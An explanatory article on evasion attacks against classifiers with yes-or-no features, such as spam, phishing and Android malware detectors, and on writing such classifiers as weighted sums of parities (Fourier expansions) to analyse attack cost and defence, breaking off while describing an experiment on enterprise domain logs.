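# Evasion attacks on classifiers with Boolean features, and the representation of such classifiers as sums of parities

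## What is a Boolean-feature classifier, and what counts as evading it?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. Many of the classifiers that protect inboxes, browsers and phones choose between two labels, malicious and benign. Many of these use Boolean features, which are properties that an input either has (written 1) or lacks (written 0), such as containing the word "invoice" or asking for permission to read text messages. In an evasion attack, someone changes some of a malicious input's features until the classifier labels it benign.

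Any function of yes-or-no features equals a weighted sum of parities. Each parity depends only on whether the number of chosen features present is even or odd. When a few parities carry most of the weight, finding the attack that takes the least effort and finding a good defence both become familiar kinds of optimisation problem.

### From a message to a row of zeros and ones

The designer of a detector chooses an ordered list of n yes-or-no questions, and a program answers them for each input. The answers form a vector of n zeros and ones. For example, a toy phishing detector might check an email for three signs: a mismatched link (one that shows one address and leads to another), urgent wording, and an unknown sender. An email with a mismatched link and urgent wording, sent from a colleague's real address, becomes (1, 1, 0). The designer can turn a quantity into a yes-or-no question by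 picking a cut-off, so the age of a web domain becomes "registered within the last month". The vector omits anything the questions don't cover, so two very different emails can share a vector, and the classifier then has to give them the same label.

For spam, the questions are mostly about which words an email contains. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and these filters had more than 250,000 features. Android malware detectors often use a scheme called Drebin, which lists the permissions an app requests, the calls it makes to the operating system and the network addresses in its code. *ADAPT* (2025) uses 16,978 Drebin features, *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) uses 185,089, and *DeepTrust* (2025) uses 1,461,078. The count varies with which apps the researchers collected, which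 parts of the scheme they used and how rare a feature had to be for them to drop it.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018) write in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that spam filters typically use yes-or-no word features, and that the best malware classifiers often rely on binary features too. Part of the reason is speed, since a program can read such features off a file without running it. Many of the informative facts are also yes-or-no, such as whether an app requests a permission.

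### Score and decision

Most classifiers compute a real number, the score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and then compare it with a threshold to choose a label. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) describe this as typical in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. In the toy detector, the score is the number of signs present and the threshold is 1.5, so the detector flags any message with at least two of the three signs.

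The score and the decision are worth distinguishing because different scores can produce identical decisions. If the mismatched link has a weight of 3, the other signs have a weight of 2 each, and the threshold is 3.5, the detector still flags exactly the messages with two or more signs. But a message with only a mismatched link is now 0.5 below the threshold, while a message with only urgent wording is 1.5 below it. This difference matters only to an attacker who wants to pass by a comfortable margin.

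The defender can also move the threshold without retraining. Lowering it to 0.5 makes the toy detector flag every message with at least one sign. This catches more phishing but also a lot of legitimate mail from strangers.

### Evasion and its cost

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on such systems partly by timing. Poisoning corrupts the data or the model during training, whereas evasion alters the inputs to a classifier that has already been trained. If a filter misses a phishing email that nobody altered to get past it, that is therefore an ordinary error rather than evasion. The altered input must also still serve the attacker's purpose. Removing a phishing email's link, pitch and pretext would get it past any filter, but the email could no longer defraud anyone.

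Evasion cost puts a number on that second requirement. Lowd and Meek start from the message x that the attacker would send if there were no filter (for spam, the email with the best sales pitch) and charge a price aᵢ for changing feature i. The cost of sending x′ instead is

cost(x′) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

With Boolean features each difference is 0 or 1, so the cost is the sum of the cost weights of the switched features. If every weight is 1, the cost is the number of switched features, known as the Hamming distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) uses this distance for Android apps. In practice the weights vary, and some changes may not be feasible. For example, *REPLICANT* (2026) notes that removing a feature from an Android app can break the malware.

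In the toy example, removing the mismatched link costs the attacker 3, removing the urgent wording costs 1, and removing the unknown sender costs 2. Starting from an email with all three signs, the attacker faces these options:

| Signs left in the email | Score | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| link, wording, sender | 3 | flagged | 0 |
| link, sender | 2 | flagged | 1 |
| link, wording | 2 | flagged | 2 |
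| wording, sender | 2 | flagged | 3 |
| link | 1 | passes | 3 |
| sender | 1 | passes | 4 |
| wording | 1 | passes | 5 |
| none | 0 | passes | 6 |

The lowest-cost email that passes has the mismatched link but not the other two signs, at a cost of 3. Removing only the link also costs 3, but the email still doesn't pass because two signs remain.

The minimum evasion cost, measured over many inputs, can be used to evaluate a whole detector. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) applied this measure to detectors of phishing websites and found a median of 2 with the full feature set, regardless of model type. More than 80% of the successful minimum-cost evasions were concentrated on three low-cost surface features. This suggests that the costs assigned to feature changes matter at least as much as the model, and that a reported evasion cost means little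 without them.

Li and Vorobeychik distinguish two goals an attacker may have. An attacker who wants to minimize the cost of the change picks the lowest-cost input that the classifier labels benign. If that input exceeds the attacker's budget, the attacker sends the original instead. In the toy case, a budget of 3 is enough but 2 is not.

An attacker after the best trade-off also cares how benign the result looks, and minimises

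β · min{0, f(x′)} + cost(x′),

where f is the score minus the threshold and β is what one point of score is worth to the attacker. The "min" is there because a lower score earns nothing until the message passes. Suppose β is 5. Dropping the urgent wording and the unknown sender brings f to −0.5, for a total of −2.5 + 3 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0 that comes from changing nothing. Dropping all three signs brings f to −1.5 and the total to −7.5 + 6 = −1.5. So this attacker cleans the message completely, where the attacker looking for the cheapest change would have left the link in.

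Biggio and colleagues argue that an attacker has reason to seek a lower score than evasion requires, because a defender can easily defeat an attack that barely crosses the threshold by adjusting the threshold slightly. They therefore fix a maximum distance from the original and look for the lowest score within it. All these formulations assume, at least in their simplest form, that the attacker knows the score function. Lowd and Meek dropped this assumption and let the attacker learn from test messages instead.

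### Why the search is hard

The standard attack on image classifiers uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the score fastest. The attack takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the score. A pixel can be made slightly darker, so each step still gives an image, and NIST considers this continuity an advantage for the attacker. But a Boolean feature, such as whether an email contains a mismatched link, can only be 0 or 1. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that in discrete spaces, gradient steps pass through points that correspond to no possible input.

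The attacker can round the result to zeros and ones, but the rounding may undo the attack. If the toy example allowed fractions, the lowest-cost email that passes would drop the urgent wording and half of the unknown sender, for a cost of 2. The usual rule rounds a half up to 1, which restores the unknown sender. Two signs then remain, so the detector flags the message.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured how much the rounding rule matters for Android malware. A gradient attack fooled an undefended neural network 49.45% of the time with the better of two older rounding rules, and every time with a rule of their own. So gradient methods can work on Boolean features if someone adapts them carefully, but their failure to find an evasion doesn't prove that none exists. One defence, PAD-SMA, had held 15 gradient-based attacks to a success rate under 17%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built an attack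 for binary features that beat it 94.56% of the time with no limit on the number of changes, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed existing evasions.

Checking every input would settle the question. For three features that means the eight rows of the table, but each further feature doubles the number of inputs. Thirty features give 2³⁰ inputs, or about a billion, which a computer testing a million a second would check in 18 minutes. That is practical once, but much less so for a defender who wants to repeat it for thousands of candidate filters. Sixty features would take the same computer about 36,500 years, and even the smallest of the Drebin vectors has nearly 17,000 features.

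### Linear and integer programs

A better approach is to write the attack as an optimisation problem with enough structure that software can rule out most inputs without visiting them. A linear program minimises (or maximises) a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are themselves weighted sums, and its variables may take fractional values. Good solvers handle very large ones. An integer program is the same thing except that some of the variables must be whole numbers, and this makes it much harder in general. If rᵢ is 1 when the attacker removes sign i and 0 otherwise, the toy attack is the integer program

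minimise 3r₁ + r₂ + 2r₃, subject to r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≥ 1.5, with each rᵢ either 0 or 1.

If the rᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program. Its solution is the impossible email with half an unknown sender, at a cost of 2. This email can't be used as an attack, but it shows that no real evasion can cost less than 2. Integer-programming software uses such bounds to discard whole groups of candidates at once, and here it would find the true minimum cost of 3.

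The toy score fits into a linear constraint because it is already a weighted sum of the features. Many trained classifiers are not. For example, a mismatched link might count for a lot when the sender is unknown and for little otherwise, and that interaction has to be rewritten before it can go into a linear constraint.

### The defender moves first

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the problem its first systematic treatment, as a game between a spam filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each change to a message. The paper formulated the search for the spammer's lowest-penalty disguise as an integer program and showed that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. On a mailing-list collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, that filter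 missed all 481, while a filter designed to account for the disguise missed 93.

That last figure overstates how well the defence works, since the simulated spammer was still disguising mail for the old filter. A stricter test lets the attacker react to the new filter. Li and Vorobeychik model this as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The defender first fixes a decision rule. Each attacker, knowing the rule, then replies with a best response, the input that serves that attacker best under it. The defender should therefore judge a rule by how it performs after these replies, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. This order of moves seems realistic, since Li and Vorobeychik observe that evasion tends to be quick, while retraining a filter is costly because people have to label many new examples.

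The toy detector shows how much the order can change. Suppose that every phisher starts from the email with all three signs and gains 5 from each one delivered. On mail collected before anyone reacts, thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 catch the phishing equally well, and 1.5 looks like the better choice because it spares honest messages with a single sign, such as a first email from a new client. Once the phishers respond, the detector with a threshold of 1.5 catches none of them, because evading it costs them 3 and gains them 5. To evade a threshold of 0.5, they would have to remove all three signs at a cost of 6, which is more than a delivered message is worth, so they leave their emails unchanged and the detector catches every one. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and whether it is still the better choice depends on how much honest mail shows exactly one sign.

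Choosing between two thresholds is easy, but a defender could choose any way of labelling the possible inputs. Three features give 8 possible inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 labelling rules. With thirty features, the number of rules has more than 300 million digits, so a defender who hopes to optimise over rules needs a compact way of writing them down.

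## How can any Boolean-input function be written as a sum of parities?

A table of labels for every input needs 2ⁿ entries when there are n features. The Fourier expansion writes the same function as a sum of 2ⁿ parities, each multiplied by a coefficient. In general this is no shorter than the table, but it is useful when most of the coefficients are zero or tiny. Each coefficient also has a meaning that a single table entry lacks.

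The name comes from an analogy with sound, where a Fourier expansion splits a signal into sine waves. Here it splits a function into parities. In the standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2014) traces the idea to work that Walsh published in 1923, and some authors call the parities Walsh functions.

### Parities in two notations

Take any set S of features. Its parity, χₛ, is +1 on inputs that have an even number of the features in S, and −1 on inputs that have an odd number:

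χₛ(x) = (−1)^(number of features in S that are present in x).

The email (1, 1, 0) has a mismatched link and urgent wording but a known sender. The parity of {link, wording} is +1 on this email because both features are present, while the parity of {link, sender} is −1 because only one is. The parity of the empty set is +1 on every input, since zero is even, so it acts as the constant term. A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets, so there are as many parities as possible inputs.

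Much of the literature uses +1 and −1 for features instead of 0 and 1. The conversion is zᵢ = (−1)^xᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ, or xᵢ = (1 − zᵢ)/2 in reverse, so an absent feature becomes +1 and a present one −1. The parity of S is then the product of the zᵢ in S, so a sum of parities is a polynomial in which no variable appears squared. Any zᵢ² equals 1 and drops out. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) and Panda and Vorobeychik's *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs* (2018) use 0 and 1, while *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses +1 and −1.

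O'Donnell admits that encoding "present" as −1 isn't natural from the point of view of logic. With this encoding, a feature that makes an input more suspicious usually gets a negative coefficient.

### Why every function has an expansion

The proof starts with a function that is 1 at a single input a and 0 everywhere else. For each feature i, the factor

(1 + (−1)^aᵢ (−1)^xᵢ) / 2

is 1 if x and a agree on that feature and 0 if they don't. The product of all n factors is therefore 1 when x = a and 0 otherwise. For a = (1, 1, 0), in the ±1 notation, it is (1 − z₁)/2 · (1 − z₂)/2 · (1 + z₃)/2. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each set of features, and the result is

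(1/2ⁿ) Σₛ χₛ(a) χₛ(x).

Any function f is a sum of such pieces, one for each input a, with the piece for a multiplied by f(a). At a given x, only the piece for a = x is non-zero, and it contributes f(x). Collecting the terms that belong to each set S gives the Fourier expansion:

f(x) = Σₛ f̂(S) χₛ(x), where f̂(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₐ f(a) χₛ(a).

The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average, over all 2ⁿ inputs, of f times the parity of S. The argument does not require f to have only two values, so it applies to a classifier's scores as well as its decisions.

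If the decision f takes the values +1 and −1, the product of f and the parity is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree. The coefficient is therefore the fraction of inputs on which they agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. It is 1 when f is that parity and 0 when the two agree on exactly half of the inputs.

### Orthonormality, uniqueness and Parseval's identity

The proof that a function has only one expansion uses the product of two parities, χₛ and χₜ. A feature in both S and T contributes the same sign twice, so it cancels. The product is therefore the parity of the set U of features that are in exactly one of S and T.

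If S = T, then U is empty and the product is 1 everywhere. If S and T differ, U contains at least one feature, say i. Pair each input with the input that differs from it only in feature i. The parity of U is +1 on one member of each pair and −1 on the other, so its average over all inputs is 0. Hence

average of χₛ χₜ = 1 if S = T, and 0 if S ≠ T.

Mathematicians call such a family orthonormal. The parities behave like perpendicular arrows of length 1, if the dot product of two parities is taken to be the average of their product. De Wolf notes that some authors scale this average differently, in which case the parities no longer have length 1.

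This expansion is unique. Suppose f = Σₛ c(S) χₛ for some numbers c(S). If we multiply both sides by χₜ and average, every term on the right vanishes except c(T). The left side becomes the average of f times χₜ, which is f̂(T), so c(T) = f̂(T) for every T.

The same cancellation gives Parseval's identity. Squaring the expansion produces products of pairs of parities, and averaging removes all of them except those where the two parities are the same:

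average of f² = Σₛ f̂(S)².

When a decision is always ±1, its square is 1 at every input, so its squared coefficients add up to 1. Each squared coefficient is therefore its term's share of the total, and measures how much is lost by dropping that term.

These averages count all 2ⁿ inputs equally, as if a coin toss had set each feature, but real email isn't distributed that way. The expansion still holds exactly at every input. But a term with a small share of the uniform average could matter a great deal on the messages people actually send.

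*Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) deals with features that are independent but not equally common. It replaces the parities with a family of functions, proposed by Bahadur, that is orthonormal in that case. This doesn't cover features that tend to occur together, as urgent wording and mismatched links presumably do. Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*, apply the parity expansion to detectors of malware and hate speech and keep the uniform average. They defend this choice on the grounds that their method worked on several real datasets, which is evidence for the method more than for the assumption that all inputs are equally likely.

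### The toy detector in full

Let f be the toy detector's decision, with +1 for phishing and −1 for benign. The detector flags any email with at least two of the three signs. Sign 1 is the link, sign 2 is the wording and sign 3 is the sender. The table shows f next to four of the eight parities.

| Signs present | χ₁ | χ₂ | χ₃ | χ₁₂₃ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
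| link | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| wording | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| sender | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| link, wording | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| link, sender | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| wording, sender | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| link, wording, sender | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The columns for χ₁ and f agree in two rows (link alone, and wording with sender) and disagree in six. The coefficient of the link is therefore (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The other two signs have the same coefficient by symmetry. The column for χ₁₂₃ agrees with f in six rows and disagrees in two, which gives +1/2. The constant is 0 because the detector flags exactly half of the inputs, and each two-feature parity agrees with f in four rows and disagrees in four. So the whole expansion is

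f = −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ − ½χ₃ + ½χ₁₂₃.

A few inputs confirm it:

- Link and wording: ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, so the detector flags the email.
- All three signs: ½ + ½ + ½ − ½ = 1, flagged.
- Link only: ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, not flagged.
- No signs: −½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = −1, not flagged.

The four squared coefficients are ¼ each, so they add up to 1, as Parseval's identity requires. O'Donnell uses the same function, with the signs reversed, to represent the majority vote of three voters.

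The degree of a function is the number of features in the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, so this decision has degree 3.

The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of features, n. Applying the coefficient formula separately to each of the 2ⁿ sets takes about 2²ⁿ additions and subtractions. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which O'Donnell describes, reuses intermediate results across the sets and needs only about n·2ⁿ. For thirty features, that is about 32 billion operations instead of a billion billion. Neither method is possible with the thousands of features in a real malware detector. Estimating a single coefficient takes much less computation. Raviv and colleagues point out that averaging f times the parity over many random inputs gives a good estimate.

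### What switching one feature does

Suppose x′ is the same as x except that feature i is switched, either from present to absent or the other way round. This reverses the sign of every parity whose set contains i and leaves the others alone. A term f̂(S)χₛ(x) that reverses its sign changes by −2 times its old value. Adding up these changes gives the bit-flip identity:

f(x′) − f(x) = −2 Σ f̂(S) χₛ(x), where the sum runs over the sets S that contain i.

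Suppose the email with a link and urgent wording loses the wording. This flips the sign of the two terms that depend on the wording, −½χ₂ and ½χ₁₂₃. Each was +½, so each falls by 1. That lowers f from +1 to −1, and the email passes.

Removing the wording from the email with all three signs does not change the decision. Here −½χ₂ is +½ and ½χ₁₂₃ is −½, so their sum is 0. This is the correct result because two signs remain. The terms that contain a feature are enough to work out the effect of switching it, which makes the identity useful for computing attacks. Switching several features at once reverses the parities whose sets contain an odd number of the switched features.

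Together with Parseval's identity, this identity also shows how often switching a feature changes the decision. A switch either leaves a ±1 decision alone or changes it by 2, so the sum in this identity is always 0, +1 or −1. The average of its square is the fraction of inputs on which switching feature i changes the decision, which O'Donnell calls the influence of i. By Parseval's identity, the influence equals the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S that contain i. In the toy detector this is ¼ + ¼ = ½ for each sign. This matches the table, where a mismatched link changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other two signs is present, which is true half of the time.

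### Coefficients as interactions

The coefficient of a single feature is minus half the average change in f when that feature is added, averaged over every combination of the other features. Adding a mismatched link raises the toy decision by 2 in half of the cases and leaves it unchanged in the rest, so the average change is 1 and the coefficient is −½.

For two features, the coefficient formula groups the inputs into fours that agree on everything else:

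f̂({i, j}) = ¼ × average of [f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)].

If each feature adds a fixed amount to f regardless of the other, the bracket is 0. A non-zero coefficient therefore shows that the features interact. Suppose that a mismatched link adds 3 to a score when the sender is unknown but only 1 otherwise, and that an unknown sender adds nothing by itself. The bracket is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2, so the coefficient of the pair is ½. The full expansion of this score is

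1 − χ₁ − ½χ₃ + ½χ₁₃.

An interaction that did not fit into a weighted sum of features thus becomes one more term in a weighted sum of parities.

A coefficient of zero is harder to interpret because the features may still interact. The toy decision has no two-feature terms, but the link and the wording do interact. When the sender is known, an email needs both to be flagged, and the bracket is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. When the sender is unknown, either one is enough, and the bracket is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2. These values average to zero, so the interaction appears only in the three-feature term, which represents how the interaction between two features reverses depending on the third.

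The size of an interaction also depends on the notation. O'Donnell shows that every function has a unique polynomial in the 0/1 variables as well. For the toy decision it is

2x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃ − 4x₁x₂x₃ − 1.

This expression has three pair terms and no single-feature terms, the reverse of the parity form. Its coefficients measure the effect of adding signs to an email that has none, whereas Fourier coefficients average over all the emails to which the signs might be added. How strongly two features interact therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison.

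The degree is the same in both forms. According to O'Donnell, a function has degree at most k exactly when it is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k features. The toy decision has degree 3, so it can't be written as a sum of rules that each depend on only two signs.

### Expanding the score or the decision

A linear score w·x + b multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant b. Replacing each xᵢ with (1 − χᵢ)/2 gives its expansion:

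w·x + b = (b + ½ Σ wᵢ) − ½ Σ wᵢ χᵢ.

This uses only the constant and the n single-feature parities. The toy detector's score, which is the number of signs minus the threshold of 1.5, equals −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ − ½χ₃. The decision is the score plus ½χ₁₂₃. Adding this term changes the four possible scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 to −1, −1, +1 and +1.

With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the detector's score minus the threshold is −1.5χ₁ − χ₂ − χ₃, but the expansion of its decision stays the same. The decision's expansion therefore doesn't determine the weights. Raviv and colleagues prove that, for any thresholded linear score, the single-feature coefficients of the decision have the same signs as those of the score, except for features that never change the decision, whose coefficients are 0.

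Thresholding can add far more than one term. Lower the toy threshold to 0.5, so that the detector flags any email with at least one sign. In the score, only the constant changes, from 0 to 1. But the decision becomes

¾ − ¼(χ₁ + χ₂ + χ₃ + χ₁₂ + χ₁₃ + χ₂₃ + χ₁₂₃),

which uses all eight parities.

This follows because a rule on n ≥ 2 features that flags an odd number of inputs has no zero coefficients, which O'Donnell sets as an exercise. If flagged inputs are labeled 1 and the rest 0, then 2ⁿ times any coefficient is a sum of an odd number of terms, each +1 or −1, so it can't be 0. Changing the labels to +1 and −1 doubles every coefficient and then subtracts 1 from the constant. The new constant would be 0 only if the rule flagged exactly half of the inputs, which is impossible because half of 2ⁿ is even. With thirty features, the rule "flag anything with at least one sign" therefore has a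 score with 31 terms and a decision with 2³⁰, more than a billion.

Majority rules, which flag an input when more than half of its features are present, also keep weight on parities of more than one feature as the number of features grows. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) show that the total squared weight on parities of each odd size approaches a positive limit, which is 1/(3π), or about 0.11, for parities of three features.

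The choice of which function to expand therefore matters. If the score is known and has few interactions, its expansion is short and also shows how far each change moves an input towards the threshold. If only the labels are known, or if the defender wants to choose the labels directly, the decision is the function to expand, and the number of terms can be very large. If the decision thresholds a linear score, then by Chow's theorem no other decision rule has the same constant and single-feature coefficients. Those n + 1 numbers therefore identify the rule, although adding up their terms doesn't reproduce it.

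Many of the billion terms may also be negligible. In the thirty-feature rule, the constant is almost exactly 1, and every other coefficient is about two billionths in absolute value. Keeping only the constant gives a rule that flags every email. This rule is wrong on only one of the billion inputs, the one with no suspicious signs, but that input might account for most of the legitimate mail.

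## When are a few parities enough?

How well a shortened expansion works depends on the size of the coefficients dropped and on which inputs occur in practice.

### The cost of dropping terms

Let g be the sum of the terms a defender keeps. The difference f − g is the sum of the dropped terms. That is itself a Fourier expansion, so Parseval's identity applies to it:

average of (f − g)² = sum of f̂(S)² over the dropped sets S.

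The left side is the mean squared error over all 2ⁿ inputs. For a fixed number of terms, the defender minimizes this error by keeping the Fourier coefficients with the largest absolute values and using them unchanged as weights. Moving one weight by λ away from its coefficient adds exactly λ² to the error, so small estimation errors do little harm. By a standard bound, averaging over about 4,200 random inputs estimates a coefficient to within 0.05 with 99% probability, and an error of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error.

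Dropping ½χ₁₂₃ from the toy detector gives a mean squared error of ¼. The remaining terms add up to the detector's score, which differs from its output by ½ on every input but has the right sign on all eight.

To give the same decision as f, g only needs to have the same sign. Where the signs differ, g differs from f by at least 1, so the fraction of inputs with the wrong sign can't exceed the mean squared error. Duan (2016), in *Effective Detection of Security Compromises in Enterprises Using Feature Engineering*, credits this bound to Mansour and applies it to a single parity with a coefficient of 0.9. The mean squared error is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the sign is wrong on at most 19% of inputs. A coefficient of 0.9 means that the parity and the decision agree on 95% of inputs, so the sign is actually wrong on only 5%.

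A stricter condition guarantees that the sign stays the same on every input. The absolute values of the dropped coefficients must sum to less than 1, because the dropped terms can never add up to more than that sum. Dropping any one term of the toy decision meets this condition. Dropping both χ₁ and χ₂ doesn't, and the remaining −½χ₃ + ½χ₁₂₃ is 0 on four of the eight inputs. Long expansions often fail the condition because many tiny coefficients add up. In the thirty-feature rule, the squares of the dropped coefficients sum to about four billionths, but their absolute values sum to almost 2.

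### When low-degree terms carry the weight

Call the sum of the squared coefficients of a group of parities its weight. Large parities have little weight when switching one feature seldom changes the decision. The influence of a feature equals the weight of the parities that contain it, so adding up the influences of all features counts each set S once for every feature in it:

total influence = Σ |S| f̂(S)².

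Parities of k or more features contribute at least k times their combined weight to the total influence, so that weight is at most the total influence divided by k. In the toy detector, the total influence is 1.5, so the three-feature parity can have a weight of at most ½, and its actual weight is ¼.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved the best-known result about low-degree weight in 1993. It applies to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth, the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, stays within a fixed limit however many inputs there are. A blocklist such as "flag if (mismatched link and unknown sender) or (urgent wording and attachment)" is a circuit of depth 2. Nearly all the weight of a fixed-depth circuit lies on parities whose size is at most a power of the logarithm of the number of gates, with an exponent that depends on the depth.

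A learner can therefore approximate the circuit by estimating only the low-degree coefficients from random labelled inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models*, describe the running time as quasipolynomial, which is far less than 2ⁿ for large n but more than any fixed power of n. The guarantee can be empty for small problems. With 100 gates, the base-2 logarithm is about 6.6 and its square is about 44, which is more than the number of features in the thirty-feature example.

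Detectors that threshold a weighted sum do worse by this measure. For a majority rule over many features, the weight on single features approaches 0.637. Parities of three, five and seven features add 0.106, 0.048 and 0.028, so stopping at degree 7 leaves an error of 0.18. The weight beyond degree k is roughly 0.51/√k, so halving the error takes four times the degree, and an error of 0.01 would need a degree of about 2,600. Peres proved that this weight is at most a constant divided by √k for every thresholded linear score, so majority is the worst case up to a constant factor.

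With an odd number of features, the single-feature terms of a majority rule reproduce its decision on every input, even though their mean squared error is about 0.36. The terms all have the same weight, so the sign of their sum is the majority vote. For a detector like this, the slow decay of the expansion is a reason to work with the score, whose expansion is already short, rather than a sign that the detector is complicated.

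### When a small number of terms is enough

Low degree doesn't guarantee few terms. With 1,000 features, there are about 167 million parities of at most three features. Kushilevitz and Mansour, in their 1991 work on learning decision trees, used a different measure:

L = Σ |f̂(S)|.

By their lemma, at most L²/e terms are enough for a mean squared error of at most e. To prove this, they keep every coefficient whose absolute value is at least e/L. At most L²/e coefficients are this large, since otherwise the absolute values would add up to more than L. Each dropped coefficient is smaller than e/L in absolute value, so its square is at most e/L times its absolute value. The dropped squares therefore add up to at most (e/L) × L = e.

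For a decision tree, L is at most the number of leaves. Such a tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf with a label. If the path to a leaf has d tests, the function that is 1 on the inputs that reach that leaf and 0 elsewhere is a product of d factors of the form (1 ± zᵢ)/2. Multiplying them out gives 2ᵈ terms, each with an absolute coefficient of 1/2ᵈ, so the absolute values add up to 1. The tree's decision is the sum of these functions, one per leaf, each with a plus or minus sign, so each leaf adds at most 1 to L.

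A tree with 20 leaves therefore needs at most 400/0.1 = 4,000 parities for an error of 0.1, however many features there are. The true number may be much smaller. The thirty-feature rule has 31 leaves when written as a tree, but its L is just under 3, and one parity is enough. The lemma doesn't help with very small functions. The toy decision has L = 2, so the lemma's limit for an error of ¼ is 16 parities, but only eight exist.

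A function can be a sum of very few parities and still have high degree. For example, the parity of all n features has one term and L = 1, but all its weight is at degree n, so truncating it at any lower degree leaves 0 everywhere. It would make a very poor detector, because switching any single feature would reverse the decision.

A random function, which labels each input by a coin toss, has neither kind of simplicity. Every coefficient is an average of 2ⁿ random signs, and its square is typically about 1/2ⁿ, so no small group of coefficients holds much of the weight. With thirty features, even the thousand largest would almost certainly hold less than a ten-thousandth of it. Coin tosses make every labelling rule equally likely, so nearly all possible rules are like this, and the rules that people write and programs learn can have short expansions only because they are unusual.

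### When real inputs are not uniform

These results all use averages that weight every possible input equally. On real mail, the product of two different parities can have a nonzero average, so the parities may not be orthogonal.

Suppose a detector flags exactly the emails with a mismatched link, so f = −χ₁, and that the link and urgent wording are both present or both absent in 90% of emails. The average of χ₁χ₂ is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Averaging f times each parity over this mail gives weights of −1 for χ₁ and −0.8 for χ₂, although the wording has no effect on the decision. The sum −χ₁ − 0.8χ₂ has a mean squared error of 0.64, while −χ₁ alone has an error of 0.

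Regression fixes this by choosing all the weights together to minimise the squared error on the data. Here it gives weights of −1 and 0. But each weight depends on which other parities are in the sum, and dropping a term no longer raises the squared error by that term's squared weight. If the two signs always occurred together, −χ₁, −χ₂ and −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ would all fit the data perfectly, so regression would have no unique solution. These three sums give different scores to an email from which an attacker has removed only the link.

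The problem appears in Duan's data, a set of web domains of which 97.37% are benign. The constant parity has a coefficient of about 0.95 in absolute value, and one of the thesis's example parities, on four features, has a coefficient of −0.8634. Their squares are about 0.90 and 0.75. Under Parseval's identity, the sum could not exceed 1. Duan notes that the identity fails on this data and attributes the failure to the incomplete training set. Despite its large coefficient, the four-feature parity with its sign reversed matches the label on only 93% of domains, while calling every domain benign would be right on 97.37%.

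Even a correct bound on the average error over all possible inputs may barely limit the error on the inputs that occur. Thirty features give about a billion possible inputs, and a million distinct emails would make up less than 0.1% of them. An approximation with a mean squared error of 0.001 could therefore have the wrong sign on every one of those emails. An attacker makes this worse, because a search for inputs with a low approximate score tends to find inputs whose score the approximation underestimates.

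Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, counts a failure whenever the attacker can reach an input on which the learned rule and the true rule disagree. Ordinary guarantees in learning theory hold for any distribution of inputs, as long as training and test inputs come from the same one. Gourdeau proved that no non-trivial class of rules has such a guarantee once the attacker can switch a single feature.

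That proof uses an artificial distribution, but the problem remains when inputs are uniform. Even for rules that only require certain features to be present, the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker may switch. Learning these rules is feasible if similar inputs have similar probabilities and the attacker can switch at most about log n features.

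The dependence on uniform inputs also remains when the training data may be tampered with. Klivans and colleagues let an adversary replace a fraction η of the training examples and still reach an error of 2η plus a small additional amount. But they require the original examples to be uniform and measure the final error on uniform inputs.

### A test on enterprise logs

Whether real detectors have short expansions is an empirical question. Duan studied two data sets of connections between company computers and outside web domains. The first had 45,928 labelled domains (2,175 malicious) and the second had 196,522 (5,167 malicious). Duan labelled a domain malicious if it scored at least 3 on VirusTotal, which records reports of malicious domains, and benign if it scored lower and was among the 100,000 domains with the most traffic. The rest were left unlabelled, so the test omits most of the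 obscure domains, which are presumably harder to judge.

The raw features included traffic counts and registration dates, with 63 features in the first set and 91 in the second. A program that learns if-then rules turned them into 77 Boolean features for the first set and 98 for the second, such as whether a domain has at most one sub-domain. Duan then estimated coefficients for parities of up to two features in the first set and up to four in the second. The 5 to 30 highest-ranked parities became the inputs to several standard classifiers.

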